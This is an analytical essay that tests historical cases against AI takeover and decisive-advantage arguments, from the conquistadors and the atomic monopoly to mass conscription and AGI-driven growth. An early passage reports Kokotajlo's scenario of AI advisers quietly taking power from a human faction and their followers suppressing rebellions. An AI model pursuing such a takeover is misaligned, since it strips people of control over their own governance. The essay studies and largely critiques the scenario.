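Kokotajlo doubts that equipment explains these conquests. If Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his weapons, trained them and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they got from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for about a hundred years, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

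He infers from this that an AI system might only need to be somewhat better than its rivals to take power from humans. It would not need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything. He imagines one human faction with AI advisers defeating another, with the advisers ending up as the real rulers and their human followers putting down any rebellions.

Readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said that his overall opinion had not changed.

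The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that before industrialisation Europeans expanded by winning local support and allies, and above all by deferring to powerful rulers they could not hope to beat. He disagrees with the usual story, in which constant warfare at home gave Europeans better weapons, tactics and states, with which they then conquered other continents. He objects that the defining features of this military revolution in Europe were missing from European expeditions overseas. His objections apply to much of Kokotajlo's version too. Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) adds disease as a factor in the Americas. It also argues, according to a summary from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, that Europeans came to dominate the seas by default, because local powers cared mostly about land.

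Kokotajlo and Sharman agree that allies were crucial but disagree about how much credit the Europeans deserve for having them. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, so Spaniards were roughly 1% of the force. An account of Tlaxcala, the Aztecs' enemy and Cortés's most important ally, describes the small heroic band of Spaniards as a myth that European writers created (Oxford University Press, 2021). It is at least as natural to say that the Tlaxcalans and others overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help.

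But the Tlaxcalans did not end up ruling Mexico. Kokotajlo asks why no clever local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other, since they were badly divided and Cortés even had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Part of the answer may be that Spain had two advantages that did not depend on cunning. It was risking only expeditions, which it could replace, since nobody in Mexico could reach Spain. Disease also kept weakening the Spaniards' allies and enemies for decades, while Spanish reinforcements kept arriving.

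Disease alone does not explain the two empires' collapse either. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman accepts that smallpox hit Tenochtitlán only months before it fell, killing the king and leaving an inexperienced successor, but he sees problems with treating epidemics as the only cause.

Albuquerque had no help from plague or civil war, which should make him Kokotajlo's best case, but he wanted ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Peter Gordon notes in his review of *Empires of the Weak* for the Asian Review of Books that Europeans in Asia often held their ports only because the local ruler tolerated them. The Omanis took Portuguese Mombasa in 1698 despite its European-style fortress.

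Kokotajlo also denies that he picked his cases to fit, arguing that the conquistadors did not have many failures to set against their successes. But North Africa was a large failure. Sharman points out that Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge amounts of men and money there, close to home, and gained very little. If a modest edge in weapons and diplomacy were usually enough, it should have been enough in Morocco.

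The three conquests show that a small force can prevail in a conflict among much larger ones, which is a precedent for the AI scenario Kokotajlo describes. They are poor evidence that a small technical lead is enough by itself. A small force also needs people who are divided enough to want its help, and it does much better if they cannot attack its home in return.

### Four years with the only bomb

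The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. If a technological lead were enough to give a state what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, this one should have done so.

The United States did gain something from its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped to end the war with Japan, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet Union's entry into that war in the same week contributed. The monopoly also made American promises to protect Western Europe more credible while the US was shrinking its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

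But the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years, supported a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. It also rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Perhaps Stalin would have gone further if the US had not had the bomb. Dahl's measure of power depends on comparing what Stalin did with what he would have done otherwise, and nobody can make that comparison with any confidence.

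The American atomic monopoly did not bring domination, partly because the arsenal was small and hard to use. The US had 9 bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 a year after that, and crews would have needed days to assemble them. The bombers needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet targets. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

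So the US could have killed millions of people and still faced a land war in which the Soviet army overran US allies first. Even if the Soviets had surrendered, the US would have had to occupy the largest country on Earth.

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out by starting or threatening a preventive war, one fought now because the enemy will be stronger later. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was no militarist, argued several times in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. President Truman's government never adopted the idea, and NSC-68, its main strategy paper of 1950, rejected it.

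The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. In August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviets copied it closely for their first bomb.

### Why inventors often gain less than others

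States can catch up with a rival that invents a military technology by spying or buying arms. More surprisingly, they can overtake the inventor even though they had to copy it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with adoption-capacity theory, which he applies to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He defines a military innovation as a new way of fighting, so a new machine does not count as one until somebody changes how they fight with it.

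How fast an innovation spreads, and who benefits, depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to adopt it. An innovation spreads slowly if each unit of hardware is expensive, and more slowly still if it has no civilian use, as with stealth technology. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them too, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. Adoption is also hard if it changes what the organisation sees as its main job or threatens the people at the top.

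These two obstacles favour different states. High costs protect states that are already rich. A need for disruptive change can hurt the leading power most, because an organisation that believes it is winning has little reason to reorganise, and its senior people have the most to lose from doing so.

Both cost and existing naval strengths affected which countries gained power from aircraft carriers. Most countries could not afford to compete. Britain could, and its Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. But the Royal Navy was also the best in the world at using battleships, so it treated carriers mostly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they came to use the carrier as a moving airfield that could strike on its own. Britain had fallen behind them by the time carriers replaced battleships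 as the most important ships at sea in the Second World War.

Latecomers also needed more than money to master carrier warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China's navy had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

The carrier case fits the theory well, but it cannot show that attachment to battleships was the main cause. The Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the period between the wars, which held back naval aviation for reasons that had little to do with battleships. The theory also risks circular reasoning, as Horowitz admits about arguments from culture, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

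Prussia is a cleaner example, because in the middle of the 19th century all European countries had roughly equal access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly, and it beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Other armies then reorganised along similar lines, just as France's enemies had partly copied the mass armies of the French Revolution. An advantage in organisation can be large, but rivals can see who won and study how they did it.

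In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains an advantage by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and electricity, through its whole economy, even if another country invented them. He thinks these technologies matter more than dominance of any new industry because almost every industry can use them. A common view instead attributes a country's rise to the profits it collects while it alone dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries. Spreading a general-purpose technology takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists.

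His case from the late 19th century compares Germany with the United States. Germany led the world in chemistry and made most of its synthetic dyes, although a British chemist, William Perkin, had discovered the first one to sell well. On the common view, Germany was the country most likely to gain power. The United States had weaker science, but its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, from guns and sewing machines to bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and shared technical standards helped methods spread between firms.

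Bairoch's estimates support Ding's view that the US came out ahead of Germany. Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 8.5% in 1880 to 13.2% in 1900, while the American share rose from 14.7% to 23.6%. Population alone does not explain the American lead, because the per-head index for 1913 was 126 for the US and 85 for Germany. But the US also had abundant land, coal and iron, and a huge home market with no internal tariffs. These would have helped American industry even if the US had had no more engineers than Germany, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of spreading skills.

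Ding's theory is also about slow changes in economic strength, so it does not address immediate military advantages such as the machine guns used against the Mahdists at Omdurman.

### When a lead was decisive

A technological lead is decisive if it lasts long enough for its holder to use it. Kitchener's lead over the Mahdists lasted through the campaign of about two and a half years that he needed to defeat them. The American nuclear monopoly lasted longer than that, but even in its last year the US did not have enough bombs to make the Soviet Union surrender, let alone the means to govern it.

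A state can sometimes make a technological lead last by preventing others from catching up. Britain's factories faced competition from the United States, Germany and India. The United States and Germany could set their own tariffs and hire British mechanics, and they overtook Britain or came close within about a century. India, which could not set its own tariffs, made under 2% of the world's manufactures by 1900. The 1890 restrictions on selling firearms in Africa served a similar purpose. The United States had no comparable way, short of war, to stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb.

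Whether a weapon still helps its owner after others acquire it depends on the weapon. Horowitz notes that the machine gun was good for attacking when only one side had it. European armies used it to conquer much of Africa in a couple of decades. When both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War, in which those armies spent years fighting over a few miles of Flanders.

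Even a decisive technological lead did not remove the need for other people. Kitchener needed Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers to take Sudan, and Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans to take Mexico. Britain governed India with an army, a police force and a civil service made up mostly of Indians, and by the 1940s it could no longer count on them.

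## How technology has shifted power between rulers and ruled

Britain's need for Indian soldiers and sailors gave them some power over Britain. In February 1946 about 20,000 men of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British officials doubted that Indian troops would go on putting down such revolts. Britain left India the next year, partly for this reason. Technology can shift power within a state as well as between states, because it changes how many people a ruler needs and for what.

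### Why rulers bargain

A ruler who needs many people to fight, work or pay has to bargain with them. This gives them leverage, but only up to a point. He could also do without them, replace them or force them, and he has no reason to concede more than the cheapest of these would cost him. As a rough formula, the most a group can get is

L = min(cost of doing without, cost of replacing, cost of forcing)

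Suppose a king wants to fight a war worth 100 to him, which he will lose if nobody fights. Foreign mercenaries would cost 30 more than his own subjects. Forcing his subjects to fight would cost 20, because he would need guards and many of the men would desert. So he will offer his subjects concessions worth up to 20, such as lower taxes or a say in how he spends the revenue. If a new way of guarding the men cuts the cost of force to 5, his subjects can get concessions worth only 5, even though the war needs as many soldiers as before.

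So being essential isn't enough to give people power. Enslaved people did almost all the work on Caribbean sugar plantations and had almost no say in anything, because planters used violence to keep them easy to coerce. The formula also holds only if people can refuse together, since a king can shoot one soldier who won't fight but not his whole army.

### Rowers and knights

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski applied this kind of reasoning to armies in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his view that military organisation shapes society mainly by determining who has "the ability to use violence". His main measure was the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses for military purposes. He expected a high ratio to reduce social inequality and a low one to increase it. But he did not think that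 mass service made people free, and he thought that growing armed forces tend to put everyone under a single authority.

The idea is much older than Andreski. An anonymous Athenian of the 5th century BC, known as Pseudo-Xenophon, disliked democracy but thought it fair that the poor had more say than the rich, since the poor rowed the ships that made the city powerful. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites this as the earliest known statement of the link between fighting and political rights. An Athenian warship, the trireme, had 170 oarsmen, so a fleet of 200 needed 34,000 men, about as many as Athens had citizens.

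Athens made its first democratic reforms in about 508 BC, some 25 years before it started building its great fleet. The rowers therefore cannot explain how the democracy began, though they may help explain why poor citizens gained more power in the decades after the fleet was built. Foreigners and sometimes slaves did the same rowing but did not get the vote. Corinth, which had triremes before Athens did, remained an oligarchy.

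Mounted knights are the standard example of the opposite effect. The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that the stirrup let a rider charge with a lance without falling off, which made heavy cavalry the best soldiers in 8th-century Europe. White estimated that equipping one horseman cost about as much as twenty oxen, the plough teams of at least ten peasant families. Frankish rulers therefore gave land to a small class of warriors in return for service, and those warriors came to rule the peasants who farmed it.

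Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied the next year that White had built a long chain of deductions on scant evidence. They thought the English and the Normans fought in much more similar ways in 1066 than his theory required. Riders across Asia also used stirrups, often without being granted land in exchange for service. Expensive equipment probably limited who could fight as a knight, but it did not determine how a ruler would pay for knights.

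### Railways and mass armies

Arguments from single cases like these are hard to settle, because a historian can usually find a city or kingdom that fits. Onorato and colleagues instead collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They measured the number of troops and the troops' share of the population, which is close to Andreski's ratio. For years in which a great power was at war, the averages were:

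| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until the 20th they mostly grew in line with population. Onorato and colleagues favour food supply as the explanation. An army on the march took what it needed from the surrounding farmland, and an army of a million would have starved. Railways could carry enough food, ammunition and men to keep millions in the field, and the telegraph let generals command them. Later, missiles and guided bombs made such large armies less useful.

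They tested this by estimating, for 443 country-years of war,

army = country's own level + a·(after 1789) + b·(after 1859) + c·(after 1970)

Each bracket equals 0 before the year it contains and 1 from that year on. The French Revolution began in 1789, and many scholars think it made mass armies possible by inspiring people to fight for the nation. France first made major use of railways in war in 1859, and cruise missiles became practical around 1970.

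| Change after | Number of troops | Share of population (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| 1859 | +2.03 million | +2.1 |
| 1970 | −1.17 million | −2.0 |

Many other things changed after 1859, so Onorato and colleagues controlled for the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. With these controls, the estimated increase in army size after 1859 fell to 219,000 troops and was no longer statistically significant. The increase in the share of the population who served fell less, from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2, and remained significant. Railways therefore seem to explain the size of armies better than the share of the population who served.

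States might have built more railways because they wanted large armies. Against this, Onorato and colleagues cite the economic historian Dan Bogart, who found that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise railways but did not generally build more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917, the army grew by 1,231% and the navy by a little over 150%. The result for missiles is weaker and disappears if both world wars are left out.

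France is the most surprising case because the mass army supposedly began there. The revolutionary army of 1794 had about 732,000 men, twice the previous peak of 1747 but only 2.7% of the population. By 1918 the French army was 6.6 times the size of Napoleon's in 1812, and more than 15% of the population was serving. Nationalism may have made people willing to fight, but no government could have fed an army that large before the railway.

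A ruler whose army was only 2% of the population could also fill much of it with foreigners and find the rest among the very poor. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in the 17th century, and more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. No ruler could hire several million mercenaries, so an army of 10% or more of the population had to include the middle classes. Longer railways were associated with universal conscription, under which the rich could not buy their way out, but not with conscription in general.

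### From conscription to the vote

If leverage works as the theory predicts, people drafted in such numbers should have gained something in return, most obviously the vote. Onorato and colleagues studied army size, not voting rights, but their dates for universal conscription can be compared with the dates when all or nearly all men could vote in national elections.

| Country | Universal conscription | Votes for men |
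|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

Conscription came before the vote in six of the seven countries, but the gap ranges from 2 years to 58, and in France the vote came more than half a century before conscription. Some laws did tie the vote directly to military service. Italy's 1912 reform let illiterate men vote at 30, or earlier if they had done military service. Britain's 1918 reform lowered the voting age from 21 to 19 for men who had served in the war, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

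Rulers also had ways other than the vote to win support for mass armies. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue in a working paper that governments won this support by providing public goods, taking less for themselves and building a shared national identity (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). A ruler may give up less by persuading peasants that they are French and that France is worth dying for than by letting them choose the government.

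Some soldiers gained far fewer rights than others for the same service. The sociologist Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into rights. More than 350,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, but most of those from the South could not vote for decades afterwards. White politicians in Mississippi did not need their consent, even though the government needed them as soldiers. It is also unclear whether conscripts and their families gain influence over the decision to fight. According to Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, the evidence that conscription makes leaders more reluctant to use force is at best inconclusive.

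In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a different explanation for the wider franchise, arguing that elites gave people the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of money, which would seem cheaper, is credible only while the poor are organised enough to revolt, because the elite can stop paying afterwards. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets the poor tax the rich in later years as well.

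As an invented example, suppose a successful revolution would be worth 60 to the poor over the next 20 years. The elite can pay them up to 10 a year, but will only do so in years when a revolution is possible. If one is possible every year, the poor can expect as much as 200, so the elite can buy them off without giving them the vote. If one is possible this year but only one year in ten afterwards, the poor can expect 10 this year and about 19 over the other 19 years. That total of 29 is less than 60, so they revolt. A vote that lets them collect 5 every year is worth 100, so they would accept it instead.

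In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a constant threat of revolution is less likely to produce democracy than an occasional one. They thought this fitted Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement before 1914 and introduced pensions and health insurance before its government became answerable to parliament.

Their account fits 19th-century Britain much better than an explanation based on military service does. Parliament gave more people the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when Britain had no conscription. The 1832 reform came after widespread riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (von Knebel, 2026, *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracy arose and how AI may threaten it).

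Von Knebel nevertheless doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially democratic. Libyans had about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air force to help them overthrow Gaddafi. This is a good argument against the idea that private guns protect democracy, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu and Robinson. The revolutions that European elites feared depended on strikes, crowds and soldiers who changed sides, and very little on privately owned guns.

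The two accounts also overlap. Swedish reformers campaigned for years under the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", but the government agreed to equal votes for all only in December 1918, weeks after revolution broke out in Germany. Sweden had not fought in the war. Conscription gave the reformers a good argument, but the government probably gave in when it did because it feared revolution. A mass army can also make a revolution more likely to succeed, because the government has to ask conscripts to shoot people like themselves. In Petrograd in 1917, conscripts mutinied and the tsar abdicated within days.

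Russia then became a dictatorship. In the Second World War Stalin's government put more than 30 million people in uniform and never offered them a free election. In terms of the formula above, the government would have lost an enormous amount without them, but it could force them to serve fairly easily because it had made refusal extremely dangerous and organised opposition almost impossible.

### Guns without votes

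Firearms are the hardest case for the theory that weapons determine who rules. A peasant could learn in weeks to fire a gun that could kill a knight who had trained since childhood. If cheap weapons that anyone can use give ordinary people power, Europe should have become democratic soon after infantry with handguns started winning major battles in the early 16th century. But the first large European state to hold elections in which nearly all men could vote was France in the 1790s, and it did not adopt them for good until 1848.

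For most of the time in between, monarchs became stronger, partly because of cannon. Cannon could knock down the castles from which nobles had defied their kings, and few nobles could afford many. Charles VII of France drove the English from Normandy in about a year, in 1449–50, with the help of a large artillery train. Later fortresses, with low, thick walls, withstood cannon much better, but they cost so much that they also favoured whoever could collect the most tax.

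Handguns were cheap, but armies were expensive. Musketeers were slow to reload, so they had to fight in drilled formations under officers, and they depended on others for powder, food and pay. When German peasants, some of them armed with guns, rebelled in 1524–25, the princes' professional soldiers defeated them, and perhaps 100,000 people died. Armies took less than 2% of the population on average, so a ruler could fill his ranks without the cooperation of most of his subjects.

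A weapon probably gives people leverage when rulers need a large share of them to use it and cannot easily hire or force someone else, and its price matters much less. A defender of the theory could say that firearms weakened the nobles first and helped ordinary people later, but a theory that allows a delay of three centuries would fit almost any outcome.

### Wages in the first factories

Workers can bargain with employers for the same reason that soldiers can bargain with kings. Britain's early factories tested what happens to that bargain when machines do more of the work. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages after allowing for prices) rose by only 12%. Wages relative to output per worker therefore changed by a factor of

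1.12 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 0.77

This is a fall of about 23%. Profits took a growing share of national income. Allen called the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

Machines had replaced some of these workers. Handloom weavers earned good wages in the 1790s, when new spinning machines supplied them with cheap yarn, but power looms later ruined them. Some textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–16. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops against them. Trade unions were illegal until 1824. The workers' economic and political weaknesses reinforced each other, since a parliament of property owners decided how they could resist.

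Machines were not the only reason wages grew slowly. Britain's population more than doubled between 1780 and 1840, so more people competed for jobs, and the long war with France made food expensive. Allen argues that the new technology needed a lot of capital, so profits had to rise until enough had accumulated. The wage figures are disputed, and Gregory Clark's estimates show faster growth.

The pause in wage growth then ended, and between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by about 123% while output per worker rose by about 90%. Most working men could not vote until 1867 or later, so the vote cannot have started the recovery, although it may have helped afterwards. Factories, mines and railways still needed enormous numbers of workers, who could strike. Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal gave workers unusual power, because a fairly small number of miners and railwaymen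 could cut off a whole country's energy. Oil needed fewer workers and flowed through pipelines, so strikes were less effective. On his account, workers gained leverage from their position in the production process as well as from their numbers.

### Radio in Germany

A ruler can also reduce what he has to concede by changing what people want. Radio let one person speak to millions at once, and two very different German governments used it within a few years of each other. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) compares districts with strong and weak radio reception. Reception depended on the distance to transmitters and the hills in between, so differences in access were partly unrelated to local politics.

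From 1929 Germany's democratic government broadcast political news that favoured it and mostly kept the Nazis off the air. During this period the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with better reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of radio. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, radio helped the Nazis instead. Afterwards it brought them new party members and led ordinary people to denounce Jews more often, which replaced some of the work of the secret police.

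The national results limit how much radio can have mattered. The Nazis rose from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 although radio was working against them. Their vote rose from 33.1% in November 1932 to 43.9% in March 1933, but even that gain was not due to radio alone, since the Nazis also controlled the police, beat up their opponents and arrested thousands of Communists.

Radio's effect also depended on listeners' existing views. Anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had long been common, and they backfired where it had been rare. The same equipment first helped the republic and then helped destroy it. But radio favored rulers over the ruled, because a government could easily take over the few transmitters and listeners could not reply.

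### Does technology decide?

Claims of this kind can be criticized as technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its political and social order. Karl Marx gave the most famous version when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, takes Marx's version as the start of the modern debate.

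The cases above support critics of technological determinism. Triremes coexisted with both democracy and oligarchy, mass conscription with both elections and Stalin's dictatorship, and radio with both the Weimar Republic and Hitler's dictatorship. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009) quotes the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral, and argues that its effects depend on what people choose to do with it. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have also long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinism. People who think that a technology and its effects are unavoidable have little reason to argue or vote about them.

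The political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in 2015 that both sides can be right at different scales. Researchers who study one factory or regiment will find people making choices. Over centuries and across many states, however, military and economic competition limits which choices last. States that adopt a stronger arrangement conquer others or frighten them into copying it, and those that refuse become poorer or disappear. Dafoe called this military–economic adaptationism. On this view, technology shapes society by changing which arrangements win, even if nobody intends the result.

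Japan's history shows how military threats can push rulers to dismantle hereditary privilege. Japanese armies used guns on a huge scale in the late 16th century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country and restricted foreign contact, they had no serious rivals, so for about two centuries they could let gun-making dwindle and preserve a hereditary class of swordsmen. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded trade. Within 25 years a new government had introduced universal conscription and abolished the samurai's privileges, although many of its leaders were samurai themselves. Prussia had similarly begun freeing its serfs after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806.

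Competition between states selects among social arrangements only when three conditions hold. Rivalry has to be strong enough to threaten a state that falls behind, which it wasn't in Tokugawa Japan. One arrangement has to make states clearly stronger than the others do, and states need enough time to copy it or to suffer for not doing so. When several arrangements work about equally well, states can keep any of them. Japan later had to build a mass army, but it could wait until 1925 to let all men vote. This helps explain why railways predict the size of armies so much better than conscription predicts when countries extended the vote.

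Competition also selects for strong states, whether or not their people are well off. It favoured giving ordinary people more when states needed millions of motivated soldiers and workers, and it could favour giving them less if that need disappeared. So far, rights have outlasted the need for soldiers. The United States gave 18-year-olds the vote in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam, and they kept it when the draft ended two years later. But the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers, and automation may reduce that need too.

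## How far a lead in AI can carry a state or a company

Automation may make a government less dependent on its own people, and it could also make that government stronger than its rivals if its AI is better than theirs. At one extreme, the country with the best AI could come to dominate all the others. At the other, rivals could take only months to copy whatever it builds, and its lead would bring little besides prestige and some early sales.

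### What makes an advantage decisive

A lead is how far one actor is ahead of the next. If a company releases the best AI model in March and a rival matches it in July, the first company had a four-month lead and may have gained only customers from it. A monopoly is sole possession of a capability, such as the United States had with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Ordinary superiority is the ability to win most contests against a particular opponent. In 1898, Britain had it over the Mahdists but not over Germany.

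Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination, which is much larger than any of these needs to be. A country could have such an advantage and choose not to use it. But the advantage has to hold against all rivals, even if they join forces, and last long enough to use. The American atomic monopoly fell well short of this.

Economists have a simple formula for how much a given advantage is worth, called a contest success function. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study lobbying, and others have since applied it to war:

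p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here *p* is the probability that the first actor wins, *A* is its capability and *B* is its opponent's. The exponent *m* measures how decisive capability is in that kind of contest. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance whatever its capability. As *m* rises, the stronger side is more likely to win.

| How decisive capability is (*m*) | Chance of winning if 10% stronger | Chance of winning if twice as strong |
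|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |

Two people can therefore agree about how far ahead a country is and still disagree about whether its lead matters. In high-speed trading, the fastest computer takes nearly every profitable trade even if it is only slightly faster, so *m* is high. In an election, money and clever advertising help, but voters also choose for other reasons, so *m* is probably low. Nobody has measured *m* for a contest between states with advanced AI.

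The formula also shows why beating one rival is much easier than dominating the world. Suppose a country faces ten rivals, each half as strong, and *m* is 3. It has an 89% chance of beating any one of them, but only about a 31% chance of beating all ten in turn. If the ten pool their strength, its chance falls below 1%. The 31% figure would be higher if each victory made the country stronger, as conquest sometimes does.

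### Outgrowing everyone else

In the tentative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson suggests that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting anyone or breaking any international norm. Its economy would grow faster than the others until they hardly mattered.

This cannot happen if all economies keep growing at the same steady rate, recently doubling about every 30 years, because their relative sizes then stay the same.

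Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work people do. A company today can spend its profits on more machines, but it can't produce more workers. After AGI it could, because chips and robots would be the workers. It could spend the income from its output on more labour, which would produce more output. Together with feedback already in the economy, this could make growth speed up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

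Suppose that a leading country's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*). Its growth rate then always equals its output, so doubling its output doubles its growth rate. A follower one year behind on the same path has an output of 1/(11 − *t*).

| Years (*t*) | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 92% |
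| 9.99 | 100.00 | 0.99 | 99% |

The follower's output never shrinks and always equals the leader's output a year earlier. But the leader's output grows by a larger factor each year, so the follower loses almost all of its share while staying only one year behind.

In this example the leader's output becomes infinite after ten years, which is impossible because factories need materials and energy and take time to build other factories. The leader's share reaches 92% only when its output is doubling in 18 days. If growth stopped speeding up once output doubled every year, a leader one year ahead would settle at twice the follower's output, or 67% of the total. If growth stopped speeding up at one doubling a month, the leader would be twelve doublings ahead and have about 4,000 times the follower's output.

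The argument depends on how fast an economy can ultimately grow. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology would let output double in weeks, but this is a guess about machines that nobody has built.

### What the leader would have to do

The illustration has only two countries, which neither trade nor learn from each other. Davidson then asks what would happen in a more realistic world.

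Trade among other countries makes it considerably harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got AGI at once and all the others traded among themselves, their combined economy would be three times as large as the American one and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country therefore has to start with more than half of world output or join a trading bloc that does.

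Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar increase would put the United States at about 70%. That figure comes from multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a tiny share and, by Bairoch's estimates, never made even a quarter of the world's manufactures. A dominant bloc is easier to imagine, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

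Stopping trade would also be costly for the leader. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to relearn much of what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of the total would keep that share, and it would recover quickly if output soon doubled every year or even every week. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or separate its economy gradually. But its voters and companies would bear the losses before anyone knew whether growth would be that fast.

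Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy them, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the 20th century. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model a company sells access to, and they can take apart a chip or a robot.

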